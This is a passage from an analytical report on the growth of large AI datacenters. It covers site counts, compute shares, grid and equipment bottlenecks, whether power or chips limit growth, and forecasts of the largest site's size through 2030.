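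By late November, five sites had at least 500 MW, and two of those, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, had more than 1,000 MW. If the other sites on the September schedule open on time, 54 will have at least 100 MW by the end of 2026. The June schedule has 33 sites with at least 100,000 H100e by then. That count may be too low because it leaves out sites that Epoch AI found later, but some openings will be delayed. Google's Goodnight site in Texas, for example, was due to open in June and is now due in December.

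The number of sites with at least 100 MW nearly quadrupled in 2025, then doubled in about eight months. Growth in the early years may be overstated, because the list leaves out most AI datacenters that opened before 2024. The count of sites by compute is especially unreliable for the end of 2024, because Epoch AI later found two more sites that already had over 100 MW then, and either could have had 100,000 H100e if it was full of H100s.

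Newly discovered sites have changed the totals much more than the growth rate. Of the 46 sites on the September list, 32 were already on the June list. Those 32 alone give counts of 4, 16 and 32 for the same three dates, compared with 6, 23 and 46 for the full September list. Both sets of counts show roughly fourfold growth in 2025 and a doubling in 2026.

Measurement errors matter most for sites close to the threshold. Epoch AI's power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a site listed at 105 MW could have only 80. Raising the minimum to 140 MW gives counts of 4, 20 and 40, again doubling in 2026.

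### More sites or larger ones?

Both the number of large sites and their average size have grown, but the number has grown much faster. These figures cover all sites with at least 100 MW:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | September 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 6 | 23 | 46 |
| Total IT power | 1.0 GW | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW |
| Average per site | 162 MW | 225 MW | 258 MW |
| Median site | 153 MW | 202 MW | 196 MW |

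From the end of 2025 to September 2026, total power at these sites grew 2.3-fold, mainly because the number of sites doubled. Average power per site rose by only 15%, and median power hardly changed. A few very large sites raised the average, while many others had only just passed 100 MW.

Of the 23 sites that passed 100 MW in those eight months, 14 had no AI capacity on the list at the end of 2025. The other nine were smaller sites that expanded. Some of the 14 may be converted older datacenters. GlobeSt reports that Prometheus began as a conventional datacenter in 2017 and that Meta turned it into an AI site in 2025.

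Companies have also expanded in different ways, and can get over a gigawatt from two campuses or from many medium-sized ones. Google had 14 of the 46 sites, none above 453 MW. Meta went from 3 sites to 11 in 2026, and only one of them, Prometheus, had more than 180 MW. SpaceXAI had two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with almost 1,300 MW between them.

### The largest site's share of the world's compute

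In November 2026, the largest site had about 3% of the total compute of all AI chips sold by then. The shares below are somewhat higher for their dates because they mostly leave out chips that weren't running yet.

| Date | Largest site | World compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 370,000 H100e | about 15 million H100e | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | 690,000 H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 3.4% |
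| September 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | about 32 million H100e | 3.5% |

The October total counts chips delivered to customers. The March total allows three months for installation, and the September total comes from Epoch AI's estimated coverage.

If world compute has kept growing at the same pace since September, it was about 39 million H100e at the end of November. Colossus 2, after its latest expansion, made up about 3.8% of that total. Because coverage is uncertain, the true share could be about a third lower or 70% higher.

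If the largest site's share of the world's AI compute stays at 3.5%, at most 28 sites can be that large, however much the total grows. But the number of sites that could have 100,000 H100e rises with the total, from 150 when the world has 15 million H100e to 320 when it has 32 million.

The actual counts show the same contrast. At the end of 2024, five sites on the June list, including the record holder, had at least half the record holder's compute. The number was also five at the end of 2025, in June 2026 and in late November 2026. The exact match on all four dates is partly luck, but it suggests that sites near the record remain rare even as the record rises.

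Expansions like the one at Google's Omaha site also add to the number of large sites. At the end of 2025, 11 sites had at least 100,000 H100e, and nine others, not counting Zhangbei, had between 50,000 and 100,000. If every site doubled its compute, the number with at least 100,000 would rise from 11 to 20. The number of "large" datacenters is therefore growing fast partly because the definition of "large" stays fixed while chips improve and sites expand.

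### How many announced projects will open?

Developers have announced far more datacenters than they have built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks 377 proposals for campuses above 100 MW, not all of them for AI.

| Year of proposal | Proposals | Total power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 250 | 125 GW | 500 MW |
| 2025 | 127 | 181 GW | 1,430 MW |

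The proposals are growing much faster than the sites companies open. The largest proposal, near Amarillo, Texas, is for 11 GW, almost nine times the IT power of Colossus 2.

Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of these projects, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that datacenters will use about a quarter of the planned power, but this leaves out projects that open below their planned size. If those projects used half of their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5% of planned power. However, the largest proposals may be the most likely to fail, which would lower the total.

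The pipeline can be highly speculative and still lead to a lot of construction. If only a quarter of the 306 GW proposed since 2021 were built, that would be about 77 GW, almost four times the facility power of all the sites that Epoch AI covers.

By January 2026, 12% of the projects from 2021–2024 had some capacity running, and 37% were in planning or development. Uptime Institute classified 48% as uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 3% (seven or eight projects) as canceled. Cancellations are a poor measure of how many projects fail, since a developer can leave a project on hold for years without canceling it.

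A stalled project can also restart. Satellite images showed that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had paused in January 2025. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which would make it the largest on Epoch's list.

Requests for grid connections overstate demand even more than announcements do. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request power without firm plans to build. A developer may also apply in several places for a single project. Suppose two developers compete to build the same 300 MW datacenter for an AI company, and each applies to three utilities. The utilities receive requests for a total of 1,800 MW. Once one developer wins and picks a location, the developers withdraw 1,500 MW of requests, although the AI company still wants as much power as before. Many withdrawn requests are therefore only weak evidence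 that demand has fallen.

Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by including a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of being finished. Uptime Institute, for example, lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 7,000 MW, while Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in 2028.

### Where the sites are

In September, 42 of the 46 sites with at least 100 MW were in the United States, three were in China, and one was in Malaysia. All ten sites with at least 300 MW were in the United States. By early November, the Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, had 473 MW, more than all but four American sites.

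In the United States, Texas has the most sites on Epoch AI's list, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. Many of the newer sites are in the Midwest and South, near major power infrastructure and fiber networks.

The United States is much less dominant among datacenters of all kinds. Pilz and Heim estimated that about a third were in the United States, a quarter in Europe and a fifth in China. According to IDCA, the United States accounts for 43% of datacenter electricity use, China for about 13% and Germany for 8%.

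Part of the difference comes from where Epoch AI has looked. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that three of the more than 60 sites on the list in July were in China. By September the list had grown to 86 sites, still with only three in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. China probably has more sites above 100 MW than the list shows. An unlisted Chinese campus the size of Colossus 2 is much less likely, because it would be hard to hide from satellites and would need a large share of the country's scarce AI chips.

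## Do power and construction hold datacenters back when chips are available?

Power and construction do hold datacenters back, mainly by delaying them and limiting where companies can build. Gigawatt sites in the United States have taken roughly 15 to 30 months to build, but in some cities a new grid connection takes seven to ten years. In late 2025, Microsoft had chips that it couldn't plug in. By early 2026, chips were again the tighter limit for American companies as a whole, while power probably remained the tighter limit in Europe's main datacenter cities.

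### From bare land to running chips

A developer has to secure land, money, permits and power, put up a building, fill it with cooling and electrical equipment, and then install and test the chips. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that this can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Most published build times are shorter because they are measured from the start of construction.

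| Stage | Typical time | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Land, finance and permits | Varies widely | Grid application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | 2–10 years, depending on the region | All other stages |
| Delivery of transformers and other large equipment | Over 1 year, and 3–5 years for some parts | Permits, construction |
| Construction | 12–36 months | Equipment delivery |
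| Fitting out, testing and installing chips | 5–6 months | Construction of the next building |

The grid connection times and the upper end of the construction range come from Song and colleagues. The lower end of the construction range comes from a report by the research firm Sightline Climate, which Axios summarizes in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Because the stages overlap, their times don't simply add up. A building can open only when the last of three things arrives:

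opening date = the latest of (building ready, power available, chips delivered) + time for installation and testing

Song and colleagues give a lead time of seven years for new projects in Virginia. In Dallas, the lead time is two and a half years. If construction takes two years, a developer who started building at once would have an empty building for five years in Virginia, but for only six months in Dallas.

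Large campuses open one building at a time. At New Carlisle, Amazon had seven of 30 planned buildings running within seven months of starting construction in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI expects the tenth and last building at a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, to start running in November 2028, six months after its construction finishes.

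A datacenter's outer walls are often quick to build compared with the rest of the work. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver a 50 MW datacenter in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up very fast because it used precast parts, but equipment arrived late and took much longer to install than expected. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building took 10–11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

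### How long does a gigawatt take?

Epoch AI has studied how long the largest American sites take to reach 1 GW of facility power. It dates three milestones for each site:

- **Start of construction:** the first visible land clearing or building work, from satellite images or permits.
- **First operation:** the first sign that the site is drawing power, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, Epoch AI assumes this comes 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the equipment isn't there yet.
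- **1 GW:** the first date on which the whole campus has at least 1 GW of facility power. At Epoch AI's standard overheads, that is about 710–830 MW of IT power.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, which none had done yet. The second column of the table comes from a chart described in Aigazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year*, which is a weak source. Its figures fit Epoch AI's range except the one for Prometheus, which is far outside it. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power and its standard overheads.

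| Site | Forecast time to 1 GW | Forecast date | What happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 1 year | February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and June |
| New Carlisle | almost 2 years | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW by late March |
| Stargate Abilene | 2.1 years | July 2026 | Passed 1 GW around November |
| Fairwater Atlanta | about 3 years | March 2026 | About 760 MW |
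| Ridgeland | 3.6 years | After 2026 | Below 760 MW |
| Prometheus | 8.7 years | May 2026 | About 810 MW |

Epoch AI expected five of these sites to pass 1 GW by July 2026, but only two did. Colossus 2's one-year figure was its owner's projection. By Epoch AI's dates, the site took 13 to 16 months, which is still the fastest time in the table among sites with good dates.

Some misses had causes other than construction delays. Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case from the start. Prometheus has such a long forecast time because it began as a conventional datacenter in 2017, and the *Changelog* records that Epoch AI stopped counting five older datacenters and a tent building at the site in April 2026.

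The estimated build time also depends on the start date. DataCenterNews reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024, only 16 months before Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1 GW. The forecast of almost two years implies an earlier start, perhaps because Epoch AI counts land clearing.

It is even harder to tell from outside when a building starts running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, based on four finished buildings. Five days later, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW because an Oracle post implied that only two of them were running. It also moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. Capacity estimates also rise in jumps, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first records it above 1 GW.

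### Waiting for the grid, equipment and workers

Grid connections are the slowest step in most of the large markets that Song and colleagues compare. Lead times for new projects are 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Frankfurt, London and Virginia, and 5 in Atlanta. Only Sydney, Dallas and Mumbai have lead times of 3 years or less, and construction can take about that long.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large customers, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Datacenters accounted for about 357 GW of the requests, or over 87%. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that datacenter demand to be phantom. The remaining 46 GW or so is still more than half of the state's record demand.

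Texas now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Several grid operators have also stopped serving applicants in order of arrival and now prioritize the projects that are most ready to build. These rules help serious developers but don't add power lines.

Electrical equipment is also scarce. The International Energy Agency found that waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to Song and colleagues. By June 2026, GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had sold three to four years of output in advance on their main product lines. Suppliers quoted waits of three to five years for the bushings for a transformer's voltage-adjusting device. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so these waits won't shorten quickly.

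Buyers can reserve a place in the queue by paying in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that prepayments of 10–15% are now normal for on-site power systems, which puts developers with less money at a disadvantage. If a developer cancels a datacenter, the equipment isn't necessarily wasted, because the supplier can sell it to the next customer in line.

Construction also needs many workers. Abilene had around 3,000 on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* says that shortages of labor and materials could delay construction by a year or more. Oracle's chief executive, however, called the company's expansion plans realistic. Developers have started using more factory-built modules, which need fewer skilled workers on site.

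### Local opposition

By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had filed bills for temporary bans (moratoria) on new datacenters. Most of these measures affect little construction. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and developers had plans for less than 5 MW there. At least four counties in Indiana have enacted moratoria, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no datacenters in those counties, only early-stage plans.

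Opposition matters more when a project depends on a particular permit or pipeline. For example, the developers of Project Jupiter, a 2.2 GW Stargate campus in New Mexico, planned two gas power plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter permit rules apply. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, the regulators later postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing.

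In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the campus depended on a single new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, and in November Epoch AI still listed the completion date as 2028.

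### Will half of the capacity planned for 2026 be late?

*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate counted 140 projects, totaling 16 GW, due to open in 2026 and expected 30–50% of the projects to be delayed. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Datacenters typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity had little chance of opening on schedule.

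Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that much of this capacity was never realistic for 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Over the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for datacenters that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented space by less than 5%.

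SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, which could be wrong even though it hasn't changed. But the company is right to object to counting every announcement. The record of the gigawatt sites also suggests that projects well under way often slip by a few months, which is a much smaller problem than losing half of the year's capacity.

Some apparent delays come from misreading the schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* treats the whole 1.4 GW Shackelford campus as due in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the campus's developer had promised only the first building by then. SynMax, the satellite analytics firm whose analysis the article uses, thought that even this building would more realistically be ready in 2027.

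### Ways around the grid

The most common way to avoid the queue is to generate electricity on site. Abilene started with gas turbines and added grid power as it grew. For Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 6.8 GW of generation that Stargate developers are building for themselves.

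Datacenters that generate their own power from gas don't have to wait for the grid, but they do have to wait for turbines, air permits and sometimes a pipeline. Project Jupiter faced all three waits. Epoch AI also expects on-site plants to raise the cost of the Stargate sites, though the extra cost may be worthwhile if tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips can start running years earlier.

Batteries can store electricity for times when supply is short, but they can't replace a power plant. Colossus 2 had a battery facility before its first chips were running. In Michigan, the Stargate project is paying for battery storage to support the local utility, DTE, which will supply all of the site's electricity.

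A datacenter can also agree to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Grid operators usually judge whether they have room for a new customer by the year's peak demand, even if lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. Epoch AI describes deals in which a datacenter cuts its load 1–5% of the time, or about 90–440 hours a year. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 GW of new demand on the US grid, about a tenth of its current peak, if customers could reduce demand by 0.25%. That is a national total, so a particular substation may not have a gigawatt available.

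Reusing an existing building saves construction time. On an empty site, most of the first year goes into leveling the ground and building the foundations, frame and walls, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. Colossus 2 began with an existing building and had its first 239 MW of IT power less than eight months after land clearing started. Comparable sites take about 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Conversion helps most with the first few hundred megawatts, because few existing buildings are large enough for more.

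### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

The case that power was holding datacenters back was strongest in 2025. In March of that year, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called access to electricity the binding constraint and said hyperscalers couldn't power all the chips they already had. Late that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company lacked "warm shells", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that*. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that these are empty datacenter buildings with power and water already connected.

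The consultancy Roland Berger was still making the same case in March 2026, in *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026). But the paper is mostly about how to deliver power to dense racks and cool them. It gives no evidence that chips were going unused for lack of power in 2026.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), published in May by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the limit had moved. It accepts that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 but finds that chip production became the tightest one in 2026. Its best evidence is a set of dated statements by people who compared the two:

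| Date | Speaker | What was limiting growth |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2026 | C.C. Wei, TSMC | TSMC's wafers, not power |
| February 5, 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Right now, again, it's chips" |
| March 24, 2026 | Brad Lightcap, OpenAI | Memory, though it had been power in the past |

Much of the other evidence in the CNAS report fits either a shortage of chips or a shortage of powered buildings. Google's Sundar Pichai and Amazon's Andy Jassy said they were short of supply, which could mean either. CNAS also points out that H100s cost more to rent than they had several years earlier, but rents for chips that are already running rise whenever companies can't add more, whatever the reason.

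A power shortage can also contribute to a chip shortage a few years later. CNAS explains that a company that expects to be short of power will order fewer chips, so manufacturers build less capacity. When the company has somewhere to put more chips, manufacturers may not be able to supply enough.

In 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limited how many AI chips companies could make, and a lack of powered buildings delayed the use of some of those chips. World AI compute still roughly tripled that year, so power can't have kept most new chips idle for long. Chip production probably determined how much compute the world could add, while power determined when and where companies could use it.

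| Place and date | Tighter limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Power for Microsoft and some others, memory for total chip output | Chips in storage, HBM sold out |
| United States, early 2026 | Chips | Statements from OpenAI and TSMC |
| United States, late 2026 | Chips overall, buildings for some companies | TSMC still short of capacity, some servers unsold |
| Amsterdam, Frankfurt and London | Probably power | Lead times of 7–10 years |
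| China | Chips | Export controls, Huawei's shortage |

The late-2026 evidence is mixed. TSMC still couldn't meet demand in October, but The Next Web reported in July that Microsoft couldn't build capacity fast enough and was rationing it. In November, construction delays were one of the reasons given for unsold Nvidia servers. If packaging and memory output keep growing, more companies are likely to have chips before their buildings are ready.

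The judgment on Europe is also uncertain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Europe's publicly reported major AI datacenters combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Long waits for power are one likely reason, but Europe also has fewer large AI companies to pay for such sites. In Texas, where getting a power connection takes about as long as construction, a lack of chips is more likely to hold up a well-planned project.

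Whether chips or power is the main limit also depends on whether American companies can build abroad. CNAS warns that if the United States restricted chip exports to its allies, a shortage of powered datacenters could become the main limit again. Even without such restrictions, AI chips need a lot of power. Epoch AI estimates that all those sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand, and those sold in 2026 probably need about as much again.

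### Larger sites or more of them?

A shortage of grid power favors spreading chips across more sites. If a company has chips that need 3 GW and no utility can offer more than 300 MW in one place, it needs at least ten sites. Anthropic's five sites with Fluidstack fit this pattern, as does Epoch AI's list, where most of the growth in 2026 came from additional sites.

On-site generation has the opposite effect. If the same company can build a 1 GW gas plant at each campus, it needs only three campuses. Several of the largest current and planned sites, including Colossus 2, Project Jupiter and Meta's Hyperion, rely on gas plants built for them. A tight grid can therefore lead companies to build many medium-sized sites where there is some spare power, and a few giant ones near gas supplies.

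Construction time seems to be a weak reason to keep datacenters small. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027* finds that large projects take no longer to build than small ones once construction starts, and that the median build takes five months less than older planning models assume. These findings rest on SynMax's own data and exclude the time before construction, when large sites probably have the most trouble.

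A giant site also puts more capacity at risk from one delay. A dispute over Project Jupiter's pipeline is holding up 1,750 MW of planned IT power, more than Colossus 2 has now. If that capacity were split across ten sites of 175 MW, a similar dispute at one site would delay only a tenth of it, although the developer would need ten sets of permits.

Sites that already have power are valuable enough to attract other tenants when a tenant changes its plans. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity to other locations. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe, the developer, for a 900 MW site next door.

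## How large are datacenters expected to become by 2030, and how good have such forecasts been?

The largest AI datacenter will probably have 2 to 3 GW of IT power in 2028, about twice as much as Colossus 2 has now, and perhaps 5 to 9 GW in 2030. Forecasts for sites under construction have mostly been right about size but a few months too early. Forecasts for 2030 vary much more, with projected growth in AI's total power over about five years ranging from threefold to twelvefold.

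Forecasters list the sites that companies are building, extend past growth, or model how much compute the industry can supply and how much customers will buy. A list works for about two years ahead, because companies haven't broken ground on most of the sites that will open in 2030. The other two methods reach further, but forecasters can't check their assumptions against satellite images, as they can with a list of sites.

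### The largest sites under construction

In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked sites by the IT power they should have when complete:

| Site | Main users | Planned IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
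| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together the five would have 9.1 GW. The date for Stargate New Mexico is doubtful because Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the site to have any power before 2029.

In June, Epoch AI compared its list of sites with the trend since 2024, in which the largest site's compute grew 3.3-fold a year. Epoch expected that no site would have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the largest site would then return to the trend. The table compares the trend and its 90% prediction interval with the largest site on the June list at each date.

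| Date | Trend, H100e | Largest listed site, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2027 | 3.9 million (2.7–5.5) | Goodnight, 2.0 million |
| November 15, 2027 | 4.5 million (3.1–6.4) | QTS Cedar Rapids, 3.5 million |
| January 1, 2028 | 5.2 million (3.6–7.6) | Hyperion, 3.7 million |
| April 1, 2028 | 7.0 million (4.7–10) | Hyperion, 3.7 million |

The return to trend would be weak and brief. On January 1, 2028, Hyperion would be 29% below the trend line and barely inside the interval. Without more chips, it would fall below the interval within three weeks.

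Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin could be the next site to become the largest datacenter. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that it would have about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) when finished. Microsoft should now finish it in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would put the largest site at roughly 8 million. The largest site's computing capacity would grow about 2.3-fold a year, from Colossus 2's current 1.475 million H100e to 5 million by mid-May 2028. Its IT power would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold since mid-2024. These plans imply that the largest sites will keep growing, but more slowly, and that better chips will account for more of the growth.

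Compute forecasts depend heavily on which chips arrive. Dividing the planned power of Meta's Hyperion by its expected compute gives about 440 watts per H100-equivalent (H100e), roughly half of what Colossus 2 needs. If Meta filled the site with chips like those in Colossus 2, Hyperion would have only 1.9 million H100e.

The list could also understate how large datacenters will get. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW of facility power 13 to 16 months after construction began, so a company that starts in early 2027 could still open a very large site by mid-2028. Existing sites can grow beyond their plans, too. If Elon Musk keeps his promise to double Colossus 2's IT power, the site will have about 2.5 GW, more than is planned for any site on the list. That would be about 2.9 million H100e if the new chips are as efficient as the old ones. The trend line doesn't reach that level until July 2027.

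### How the site forecasts turned out

The record is only a year long, but it covers most of the largest sites. The last column uses Epoch AI's figures as of the end of November 2026, except for Fairwater Wisconsin.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Five sites reach 1 GW of facility power by July 2026 | Two by July, a third around November |
| November 2025 | Colossus 2 has 1.4 million H100e in 2026 | 1.475 million |
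| November 2025 | First phase of Fairwater Wisconsin opens in March 2026 | Running by mid-April |
| November 2025 | Fairwater Wisconsin complete by September 2027 | Now due in the second quarter of 2028 |
| June 2026 | New Carlisle has 820,000 H100e on June 21 | 818,000 |
| June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta has 740,000 H100e on June 14 | 769,000 |
| June 2026 | Abilene has 1.0 million H100e on November 1 | 1,019,000 |
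| June 2026 | Prometheus has 1.0 million H100e on October 1 | 770,000 |
| June 2026 | QTS Cedar Rapids has 990,000 H100e on November 15 | Below 769,000 |

Of the five sites in the first row, New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 two to four months and Abilene about four. Prometheus is still 19% short of 1 GW more than six months after its forecast date, and Fairwater Atlanta is 24% short more than eight months after its own. The median delay is about four months.

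The June forecasts did better, partly because they looked only a few months ahead. Abilene's success is also less impressive than it looks, because its original date was July and the opening date of its last two buildings is extrapolated.

Prometheus has hardly grown since late May, when it had 760,000 H100e. QTS Cedar Rapids isn't among the five sites with the most compute, so it must have less than Fairwater Atlanta's 769,000. Either the site is late or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate.

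Most of these errors are in timing. Colossus 2 was within about 5% of the size Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier, and the estimates for New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta were similarly close. The sizes of the unfinished sites are harder to judge. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the completed Hyperion campus would have 5 million H100e, but gave no completion date. The June list has 3.7 million for January 2028, which could mean a smaller campus or just an earlier stage of the same one.

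Even a short delay matters when the record grows this fast. At 3.3-fold a year, the trend rises by about half in four months:

3.3^(4 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.5

If a site opens four months late at its planned size, its compute relative to the trend will be a third lower than if it had opened on time. If Hyperion is four months late, it will open with less than half the compute on the trend line.

The trend has so far predicted the record for datacenter size better than the list has. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to hold the record at 1.1 million H100e until October 2027. The list did not include the site's expansion to 1.475 million in November, which kept the record close to the trend line. But this is one comparison over less than six months, and the list could easily be more accurate during the next gap between record-breaking sites.

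### Delays at less prominent sites

Smaller projects have slipped in the same way. Core Scientific, which was building a campus in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave, planned to start delivering powered space by mid-2025. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it later promised 250 MW by the end of that year. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer servers delayed the work, and satellite images from late October showed several buildings with no chillers. Much of the capacity arrived in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 130,000 by late February 2026.

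Few developers publish enough to allow such comparisons, but QTS lists the status of its projects on its website. Latitude Media reported in early 2026 that QTS had announced almost 5 GW since January 2024, and that about a quarter of this was due by the end of 2025 but still under construction. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images in spring 2026 showed only one building under construction at a planned 1.2 GW Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. The companies denied being behind schedule.

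Forecasts based on announcements can be wrong in both directions. Sightline Climate, the research firm that said half of 2026's projects could be late, counted 12 GW due in the United States that year, with about 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Sightline Climate's list therefore probably included many speculative projects and missed many real ones.

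Knuhtsen and colleagues' evidence for the accuracy of SemiAnalysis's own forecast is weaker than they suggest. They count their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026 as a success, but they wrote in June 2026, when the prediction had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

### Extending the trend to 2030

The best-known extrapolation comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. In 2025, they calculated that if past trends continued, the leading AI system in 2030 would need 9 GW of power, contain 2 million chips and have hardware worth $200 billion. The calculation starts with Colossus in March 2025, which had about 200,000 chips and 280 MW, and applies five years of growth:

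power = 280 MW × 2.0⁵ ≈ 9,000 MW

chips = 200,000 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 2.1 million

compute = 200,000 H100e × 2.5⁵ ≈ 20 million H100e

The cost is plausible. If facilities draw 1.3 times as much power as their computing equipment, 9 GW of facility power leaves about 6.9 GW for that equipment. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each gigawatt of server power typically costs $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At those rates, the hardware would cost about $210 billion and the total would be roughly $300 billion.

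So far the largest site has grown faster than this, and Colossus 2 already has about 50% more compute than the 2.5-fold trend implies.

Extending the faster growth since 2024 gives much larger numbers. If IT power keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will have about 19 GW by March 2030. At Epoch AI's more recent standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that site would cost over $700 billion, about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Compute would reach about 75 million H100e if it grew 3.3-fold a year, but anywhere from 23 million to over 300 million across the 2.3- to 5.1-fold range from Epoch AI's simulations. The trend is fitted to ten data points over two years, which makes it too uncertain to be of much use for 2030.

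The sites under construction give a better starting point. If the largest site has 2.26 GW of IT power in mid-2028, the record would reach about 5 GW by mid-2030 if it grows 1.5-fold a year, as current plans imply, or 9 GW if it doubles each year, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute per watt also improves 1.34-fold a year, the largest site would then have roughly 20 to 36 million H100e. These are rough estimates, and a single very ambitious builder could exceed them.

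Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so it could use more power than any one site has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4–16 GW if power use keeps growing at its current rate. It expects chip production to be sufficient. At current growth rates, training compute would be 10,000 times that of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, while trends in chip production would allow 100,000 times. This is partly because a single company can own a large share of the world's AI chips, between 10% and 40% according to a study the report cites.

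### Models of supply and demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the official projections, which model electricity use. In April 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* projected that all datacenters would use 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. A year later, the IEA raised that to only 950 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Investment had surged in the meantime, but so had shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

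Two other projections focus on chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates how much AI capacity the chip industry can supply. Enverus, an energy research firm, projects the annual output of AI chips, measured by the power they need.

| Projection | What it measures | Start | End | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity use, all datacenters | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |
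| IEA | Electricity use, AI-focused datacenters | 2025 level | Three times as much in 2030 | 25% |
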